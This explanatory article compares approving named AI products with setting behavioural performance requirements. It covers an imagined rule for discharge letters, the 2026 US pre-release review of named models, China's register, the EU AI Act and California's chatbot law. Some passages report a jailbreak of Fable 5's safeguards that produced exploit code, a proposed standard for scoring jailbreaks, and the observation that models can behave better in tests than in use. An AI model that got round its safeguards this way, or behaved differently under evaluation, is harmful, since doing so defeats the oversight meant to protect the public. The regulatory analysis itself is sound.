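# Approving named AI products versus setting behavioural performance requirements

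## What is the difference between approving a product and requiring a behaviour?

An authority that wants to control which AI systems people use can write its rule in two basic ways. It can publish a product list, which names the products, often specific versions, that people may sell or use and excludes everything else. Or it can set a performance requirement, which states the result or behaviour a product must achieve and leaves the means to the maker. Both approaches are much older than AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the performance requirement back to the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law that required builders to make the walls of a house solid but let them choose how.

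Suppose a health service wants AI to draft discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors about the hospital stay and the medicines to take afterwards. The service could approve a product by allowing hospitals to use only product X, version 4. Or it could require a behaviour by allowing any product that omits a prescribed drug in at most 1 letter in 1,000.

Product X and the figure are imaginary, but the situation is realistic. Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital trust in London, has used an AI tool for these letters since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). A second London trust had it by April 2026, and EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) names NHS England, which leads the health service in England, as the tool's manufacturer. Missing drugs are a realistic worry. In one case from *Impact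 of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a doctor had recorded changes to six medicines, two of them blood thinners, and the model's version contained no medication instructions. In the London tool, clinicians write the passage on medication changes themselves, according to the minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026).

### What the rule refers to, and who checks

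Calls for "an FDA for AI" mix two questions, whether a regulator should approve particular products and whether it should do the checking itself, in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both, deciding whether a company's evidence for a new drug is good enough before the company may sell it. A legislature could adopt either practice for AI without the other. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for a similar system for AI in October 2026. A White House adviser had ruled one out three months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

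A rule can refer to a named product or to a behaviour. Who checks compliance, and when, is a separate choice. A regulator can examine the evidence before release. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard and the regulator checks afterwards. For the discharge letters, these two choices give four possible rules.

| | A regulator checks before release | The maker declares, and the regulator checks afterwards |
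|---|---|---|
| **Named product** | Hospitals may use product X, version 4, because the regulator has examined and approved it. | Hospitals may use product X, version 4, because its maker has declared that it meets the criteria for the list. |
| **Behaviour** | Hospitals may use any tool once the regulator has confirmed that it stays within 1 omission in 1,000 letters. | Hospitals may use any tool whose maker declares that it stays within the limit. The regulator audits letters later. |

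Drugs are the standard case of a named product that a regulator checks in advance. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and define it as the power both to make a firm test its product and to refuse release based on the results. A duty to report test results without a power of refusal falls outside the definition. Aircraft regulation is similar in that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a design and separately certifies the manufacture of duplicates. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on this distinction in discussing licences for AI models. Approval of the design is generally called type approval, and it covers every unit the maker builds to that design.

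A named list can also rest on makers' own declarations. In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry for ambient voice technology, software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced 19 suppliers, and by October its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) listed 30. *Ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026), by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that NHS England checks only that an application is complete and endorses none of the suppliers. The registry is looser than a strict product list because most entries are company names with no version, and each hospital still has to do its own assurance and make its own decision.

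In nuclear power, the regulator checks behaviour in advance. The rule may set only an overall level of safety, but the operator has to use a computer simulation to show that it complies, and the regulator may insist on approving the simulation first. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead warn that this can take away much of the operator's freedom. American car makers also have to meet behavioural requirements, but they certify their own vehicles against federal standards for things like braking and lighting, and the regulator tests vehicles already on the market.

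Even if a regulator tests the product under both approaches, they have different effects when the product changes. Suppose version 4 starts to omit drugs from its letters. Under the product list, a hospital that uses it still complies until the health service removes version 4 from the list. Under the performance requirement, the product is in breach from the day its error rate exceeds the limit, even if nobody has noticed. If version 5 fixes the fault, hospitals under the performance requirement may switch as soon as it passes the test, while hospitals under the product list stay on version 4 until somebody amends the list.

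The two kinds of rule overlap, because whoever decides which products go on a list needs grounds for the decision. NHS England's official notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, requires suppliers joining the registry to hold Class 1 medical device status, complete the health service's assessment for digital tools and supply evidence of benefit in the kind of care they mean to serve. This standard is loose, since a case study counts as evidence of benefit. The FDA's standard is much stricter. Since 1962, drug companies have had to prove that their drugs work. Most product lists rest on some statement of what a product must do to be included.

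A list of approved products implies a standard even when nobody has written one down, but then nobody knows what that standard is. At the workshop that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead summarise, several participants said that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" because it looks definite while the level of safety it delivers may be unknown.

A performance requirement can also end up working like a list of approved products if a regulator writes it so narrowly that only machines of a certain design can meet it. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, quote an American court that saw little difference between requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark and requiring that a car have lights. They reply that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper than lights, and that only the rule about seeing would allow it. That seems right,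 and it suggests that a practical test of a genuine performance requirement is whether a product nobody has thought of yet could comply with it.

### Where the two fit among types of rule

Scholars of regulation usually distinguish design standards, performance standards and management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) ties each type to a stage of a firm's work. A design standard, which the paper calls technology-based, applies while the firm is acting and specifies the equipment or steps it must use. A performance standard applies to the output. Management-based regulation applies to planning. The firm must identify its own risks, plan for them and control them, while the regulator specifies neither the design nor the result.

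Food safety is their main example of the management-based type. American meat processors must identify the hazards at each stage of production and the points where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. They must then set a limit for each point, monitor it and plan what to do when a reading breaches the limit. They can start without having the plan approved, though inspectors can later find it inadequate. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals imposed a weaker duty, since firms had to write a plan for using less of them but did not have to carry it out.

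Some regulators also call management-based rules "performance-based", which makes the labels confusing. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) therefore drops the labels and classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they target one contributor to a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). The table shows the framework's own examples beside equivalents for the discharge letters.

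| Type | Example from industry | Equivalent for discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-means (design) | Install a particular type of valve | Use product X, version 4 |
| Micro-ends (performance) | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Omit a prescribed drug in at most 1 letter in 1,000 |
| Macro-means (management-based) | Set up and carry out a safety management programme | Study how AI drafting could harm patients, plan against it and keep the plan current |
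| Macro-ends (liability) | Avoid a transport accident | Cause no harm through discharge letters, and pay if harm occurs |

A product list is an extreme kind of micro-means rule. An ordinary design standard for the letters might require clinicians to write the medication section themselves, as they do in London, and any maker could build a tool that meets it. A product list excludes a rival tool with exactly the same feature until someone adds it to the list. For cars, Montgomery and colleagues contrast a limit on emissions with a rule that every car must have a certain type of catalytic converter. A product list would go further and name the permitted cars.

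The National Academies also distinguish the design of a rule from how a regulator secures compliance. A regulator can use advance approval, inspection, or penalties after an incident with any of the four types of rule. An argument for checking AI before release therefore does not by itself justify a rule that names products.

Coglianese and Lazer suggest choosing among the types of regulation based on what it costs the government to measure the result and how similar an industry's firms are, both to one another and over time. A performance requirement is workable where measurement costs little. A design standard is workable where firms are similar and their technology is stable, since one solution will suit nearly all of them. Management-based regulation has the strongest case where measurement is expensive and firms differ, provided that the regulator can make firms take the planning seriously.

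For letter-drafting tools, the model fairly clearly favours requiring a behaviour over approving a product. A hospital can count missing drugs, with some effort, by checking letters against its prescribing record. The tools also differ from one another and change often, which is a reason not to approve one by name. The model is harder to apply to AI as a whole. Coglianese and Crum, whose work is applied to public services in *Beyond accuracy* (2026), favour management-based rules for AI because its uses and risks vary so much.

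### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other. The regulator can dictate how firms run tests because it will not approve a product without the results. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. A drug company also has reason to maintain a good reputation with the regulator, since it will submit another drug in a few years.

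Product approval depends on conditions that drugs meet. Regulators can identify the product, which is a molecule, and the firms that make it, partly because those firms need patents. The risks are measurable, since toxicologists have studied harms such as liver damage for decades and know how to estimate their probability. Regulators can see testing because firms must register a drug before they try it on people. They can usually see development as well, since it is hard to sell a secret medicine to patients whose insurers pay only for recognised ones. There are also few enough firms to track. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fits these conditions poorly.

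Identity is the condition that matters most for a product list, and explaining the problem requires a few terms. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so the hospital sends its notes over a network and gets a draft back without ever holding the weights. A version is the supplier's label for a particular release. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the product's maker places ahead of every request, such as to include each drug on the patient's chart.

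A change to the weights or the system prompt can alter the letters, and the supplier of a hosted model can make either change while keeping the label "version 4". A silent update is a change of this sort that alters behaviour without notice to users or the regulator. The London tool has a further layer because NHS England built it on outside companies' models; EMJ quotes an official who named Claude and ChatGPT. Whoever writes "product X, version 4" into a rule has to decide which of these parts must stay the same.

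Carpenter and Ezell make the same point about models in general. Developers and customers can train a model further on new data or surround it with other software, and either step can change its risks. Nobody has settled how large a change creates a new product that needs a new approval. This uncertainty also makes evidence harder to pool. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but reports from hospitals running differently configured versions of one model may not be possible to combine in a meaningful way.

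The other conditions also fail. The organisation that deploys a model is often not its developer, and may lack both the skill and the access to test it properly. Nobody can assign probabilities to some AI harms, and nobody has yet imagined others. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tends to cover dangers the testers have already thought of. Similarly, banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners to observe banks in 2022, and nothing similar existed for AI developers.

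Even drug approval does not ensure that companies complete the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

They do not claim that these obstacles make approval of AI impossible, and they point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop. The 1906 American law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block new ones. Review before marketing was introduced in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. They rank enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the biggest obstacles for AI.

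Their 2024 comparison of conditions concerns the most general models and the worst harms. A tool that only drafts discharge letters meets the same conditions much better. Its manufacturer is known, any doctor would recognise the main harms, and hospitals can monitor its use. It still has the identity problem, because it runs on one of the general models. Approval looks more workable for narrow products than for the models they are built on, but how much more depends on whether the manufacturer can keep the underlying model unchanged.

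### What a performance requirement needs in order to work

According to Montgomery and colleagues, the economist David Hemenway divided a performance standard into three parts: a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers, and a test. For the letters, the requirement is that each one includes the patient's prescribed drugs, and the criterion is at most 1 failure in 1,000. The rule as stated so far has no test, and most of the difficulty lies in supplying one.

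Some standards also lack a number. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration used to joke that the purest performance standard is "Be safe," one of the paper's authors recalls. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of vegetation beside railway lines. A regulator can require that it not create a fire hazard or block views, which inspectors must judge, or that it stay at least three feet from the track, which anyone can measure. The second, tighter rule is easier to enforce but further from what the regulator cares about.

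Even a precise limit on omitted drugs leaves much undefined, such as whether a drug counts as omitted if the letter names it but gives the wrong dose, or if the doctors stopped it during the stay but the patient still has it at home. It can also be unclear whether the limit applies to the AI's draft or to the letter that the doctor signs. If it applies to the signed letter, the test measures the tool and the doctor together, so the result can worsen even if the software doesn't change. A member of the NHS England group raised this danger for the London tool, warning that clinicians may check drafts less carefully as they get used to them.

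These questions are about whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures what the regulator wants to know. Following Jacobs and Wallach, *Beyond accuracy* distinguishes validity from reliability, which is consistency under similar conditions. A program that searched each letter for the names of the prescribed drugs would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would pass a letter that told a patient to continue a drug the doctors had stopped.

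Existing research on discharge letters mostly rates their quality rather than counting specific errors. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of letters on a five-point scale without knowing which letter in each pair the AI had written. The AI's letters were less complete than the doctors' (a median of 4.5 against 5), about as correct, and more concise. Each pair had two reviewers, who both trusted 85 per cent of the AI's letters and 96 per cent of the doctors'. These results are useful evidence about quality, but they can't be converted into a rate of missing drugs.

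The sample would also be too small. If a tool's true omission rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no omissions in n randomly chosen letters would be 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3,000. An auditor therefore needs roughly 3,000 letters without an omission before claiming, with 95 per cent confidence, that the tool is within the limit. One omission raises the number to about 4,700. A busy hospital produces enough letters for this, but somebody has to check them against the records, and check a new sample after any change to the model.

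Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report that performance standards cause fewer difficulties where a regulator can measure the actual result, as with a monitor on a smokestack. A nuclear plant's performance in a meltdown has to be predicted from a model, and the firm that builds the model may interpret its own assumptions too favourably, which one workshop participant called "legitimate self-delusion". Missing drugs are common enough to count, so a regulator can measure them directly, as it does smoke. The risk that a general-purpose AI model will help somebody cause a disaster has to be predicted, as with a meltdown. A regulator that cannot measure a danger has the same problem when it approves named products, because measurable risk is also one of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for approval.

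Many tasks lack an agreed measure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the most workable standard for these tasks is for the AI to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. The Royal College of GPs, which represents family doctors, has similarly asked for independent evidence that the London tool is at least as safe and effective as current practice, according to Digital Health News. To apply that standard, a health service would first have to find out how often its doctors leave drugs out.

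Enforcing a behavioural requirement takes in-service monitoring, which means collecting data on how a product behaves after release, and a regulator with the power to act on that data. The maker usually has the best access to the data and the strongest reason to interpret it favourably. Without an independent check, the regulator has little more than the maker's word that the product meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

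American policy has favoured performance requirements since at least 1993, when an executive order told agencies to specify objectives rather than the manner of compliance. Little evidence supported this preference. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked specialists around the world for systematic studies comparing the results of performance standards with those of other rules, and found none.

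## Which approach do governments use for AI now?

Although the United States tends to prefer performance requirements, in 2026 the federal government dealt with the most capable AI models one named model at a time, under a programme it calls voluntary. China keeps a national register of named services, but a service must pass a behavioural test to be listed. The European Union mostly regulates behaviour and lets makers check their own compliance. Two American rules also set behavioural requirements, one for the AI that federal agencies buy and the other for companion chatbots in California.

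### How the United States came to review named models

The American programme began with a warning from Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, which announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it as a weapon. The White House drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release, but cancelled the signing in May about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

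Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that allows up to 30 days for review, down from 90 in the draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the review period and keeping the scheme voluntary when some people wanted it mandatory.

The order is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of it concerns the government's own computer security, but Section 3 deals with new models. Agencies build a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, then decides which models score highly enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30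 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so that they can fix their own security weaknesses. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The draft had the same sentence, which Frazier and Rozenshtein read as a pre-emptive answer to the licensing objection.

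The classified tests decide only which models the government reviews, and the order sets no pass mark. A developer whose model counts as covered learns that the government would like to review it, but not what the model must do or avoid doing to satisfy the government. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

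### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the signing, the government took two AI products off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either product. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both products for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

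The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product that had faced no export restrictions. If this reading is right, the June order was literally a licence requirement, though for export.

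It was a response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

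If those results are right, the case shows how naming a product differs from requiring a behaviour. A rule against releasing models that can find and exploit these flaws would have covered all the other models too, but the order named two products and left the rest on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the finding, but it wasn't alone in its view. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, who said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The government may have worried less about those flaws than about what else the same trick could unlock in a stronger model, but outsiders cannot tell without published reasons.

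Anthropic got its products back by changing how one of them behaved. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. By its own figures, the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations it had approved use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

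### GPT-5.6 and the White House's denial

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

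OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview with about 20 customers the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI had told the government who those customers were, and that this sort of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI also published a behavioural argument for release. It judged that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, fell below the company's own threshold for unacceptable cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but had not built a complete working attack on its own. The government did not say whether it applied a similar threshold.

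CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official disputed this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing is voluntary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration that led to "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

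Google was cooperating as well. It announced on 21 July that it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### The unpublished framework and the trusted partners

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. On 4 August, officials went through it with AI companies at the White House. They did not intend to publish it, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

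Some of the framework's contents have leaked. It covers models that have closed weights and state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the White House briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Companies should submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the company may have to limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, so no single regulator is responsible for the decision.

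Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are exempt. The reason may be that open models had not yet matched the best American closed ones. But the exemption means that the framework does not select models for review by behaviour alone. If an open model and a closed model posed the same danger, the government would review only the closed one. Nolan notes that the exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

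Companies may care as much about who chooses their trusted partners as about who controls their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme that gave selected organisations early access to models with advanced cyber skills, and had chosen the members themselves. By mid-July the government was making those choices, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House again described participation as voluntary. In effect, the government had begun to keep a list of approved users alongside its decisions about models. Nobody outside the administration seemed to know how to get on the list (The Information, *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*).

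The framework was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records and would withhold all of them in full. The index of withheld records lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had made in September.

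### Is it licensing, and what must a model do to pass?

Critics on the left and right have called the arrangement a licensing system. Adam Conner makes the most detailed case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but points out that the government has shown it can pull a model from the market, has asked another company to hold one back, and now helps to decide who gets early access. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "voluntary" request knows what might follow if it refuses. Conner also objects that Congress never gave the president this power, and that a secret process would let an administration favour companies it likes. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer, of the libertarian-leaning R Street Institute, has also called it a "de facto licensing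 regime".

The White House's denial is correct about the text of the order. No law requires developers to submit models, and no official certifies them. The order also does not let the government compel testing or refuse release, the two powers that define approval regulation. But the June action showed that export law gives the government something close to a power of refusal, which it used after release. Companies have supplied the testing themselves, partly because they have seen the government use that power. This arrangement is weaker than drug approval, and a developer willing to risk a confrontation could still release a model without asking. It is also less predictable, because a drug company at least knows which trials it has to run.

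The requirements a model must meet to pass are unknown. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues that nobody knows them, seemingly not even the administration. The post dates from June, before the framework existed, and the secret seven pages may since have clarified the requirements for the companies that have seen them. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed basic gaps, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies can share a model with foreign governments.

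The two known cases suggest that the government cares most about cyberattacks. They also suggest that it cares about safeguards at least as much as raw capability, since Fable 5 returned with the same underlying model and a better classifier. But the 99 per cent figure was Anthropic's result for a single technique, and no official has announced it as a requirement. The next developer cannot assume that 99 per cent would be enough, or that 95 per cent would be too little.

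A public standard is possible in principle. Anthropic has proposed one for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. The firms that a standard would govern should not set it alone, but a regulator could adopt criteria like these and attach numbers to them. Developers could then test their models against the rule before release, and outsiders could see whether the government treated companies alike.

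Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order despite these problems. They accepted that officials could use a classified test and their role in choosing partners to favour some companies over others, but thought it would be worse for the government to make the same interventions through private calls, with no settled process. The action against Fable 5 in June supports part of that worry, because it came from outside the process that the order had just created. Some members of Congress want to put oversight in a civilian agency with public rules.

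### China's register of generative AI services

China comes closest to a national product list for AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to file any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. The regulator publishes a register of the services it accepts, which listed 748 at the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. Local offices run a lighter process for apps built on a model that has already been through the main one, and their separate register had another 435 entries.

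Each entry in the register gives the service's name, the company behind it, its location, a filing number and a date. Officials can send an application back, although they call the process filing. The register works as a product list because a company may not open a covered service to the public until it has a number.

To get onto China's register of generative AI services, a service must meet a set of thresholds for behaviour. These first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the scheme in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare the safety assessment that the regulator expects. It lists 31 risks, from content that undermines the state or "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must build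 three sets of questions and test its model on samples from each.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

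A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the second test in the table but fail the third, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything near politics. The third test deliberately includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, where an over-cautious model would be most likely to refuse.

This is the only rule discussed here that has a number and a test as well as a requirement in words. The numbers are not very demanding, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, whereas the imaginary rule for discharge letters allowed only one. The company also writes much of the test itself, so the result depends on how hard it makes the questions. Officials deal with this partly by putting their own questions to the model before they accept a filing. Much of the standard serves censorship,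 but a government that didn't want to censor could still borrow its structure.

### Lists of chatbots for public employees

Public bodies also decide which chatbots their own staff may use, usually by name. In June 2023, for example, the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives told offices that they could use ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, and no other large language model. Staff could use it only for research and evaluation, with the privacy settings on and no sensitive data.

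In March 2024 the House blocked Microsoft's Copilot on staff computers because its cybersecurity office feared that the tool could leak House data to outside cloud services. In September 2025 House leaders announced that staff would get a version of Copilot with stronger data protection. The blocked and approved versions handled data differently but shared a name, which is a milder form of the identity problem from the discharge letters. The Senate's list is broader. In March 2026 the office of the sergeant at arms, which runs the chamber's computer systems, cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work.

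The House's stated reasons addressed where data goes but not how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. A staff member could reasonably misread "approved" as covering both. Some governments instead name the products staff may not use. Australia, for instance, banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. Such a ban leaves every other product available by default, including ones nobody has examined.

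An employer's staff can follow a list of approved AI products without testing anything themselves, and its IT department can enforce the list by blocking all other AI products. The list also applies only to the organisation that wrote it, so a mistake does much less damage than one in a national register.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the largest attempt to regulate AI without a list of permitted products. It sorts AI by use and bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Most other systems are subject to light requirements or none, though chatbots must make clear that they are machines.

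Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the Act's central performance requirement. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. The article gives no figures and specifies no test. The maker must state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it chooses the measure and reports its own result.

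Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill the gap. A maker that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but may use another method if it can show that the method works. The standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, which was a main reason the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, that November. The package postpones the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

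Most makers of high-risk systems will assess their own products. They check the system against the requirements, write the technical file, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many of the products covered by their own safety laws. A maker must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. It must also enter most stand-alone high-risk systems in a public EU database. Unlike in China's register, registration does not depend on an official deciding that the system is good enough.

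General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. These are management-based regulation: developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and as a last resort it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU can therefore also act against a single named model, but only under a published law, for breach of a stated duty or because of a serious risk, and the developer can challenge the decision in court.

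### American rules that set behaviour

While the White House was reviewing models by name, it also told federal agencies to buy AI according to how it behaves. A July 2025 executive order aimed at what Trump called "woke AI" set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral unless a user asks for a particular viewpoint. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract, and the order calls for the vendor to pay for removing the system.

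The terms apply to any vendor's model, so they count as a performance requirement, but a weak one. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for neutrality or agreed on how to measure it. Agencies rely mainly on documents from the vendor, such as its usage policy and a summary of how it trained and tested the model, plus a way for users to report bad answers. Two officials could disagree about whether the same answer on a contested subject breaches the contract. A vaguer requirement leaves more to the buyer's discretion, so the rule starts to resemble a choice between named vendors.

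California's law on companion chatbots is much more concrete. Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, names no product and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

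An inspector or a parent could check the three-hour reminder with a clock, but the law's most important duty is harder to measure. Operators must keep a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. They must publish the procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how often they made such referrals. This part is closer to management-based regulation, since the law requires the procedure but sets no limit on how often the chatbot may fail. No official examines a chatbot before launch. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so in practice much of the checking happens after someone has been harmed.

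### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it names | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review under Executive Order 14409 | Individual models above a classified capability threshold, and approved early users | The NSA decides which models count; several agencies review them | Before release, if the developer agrees |
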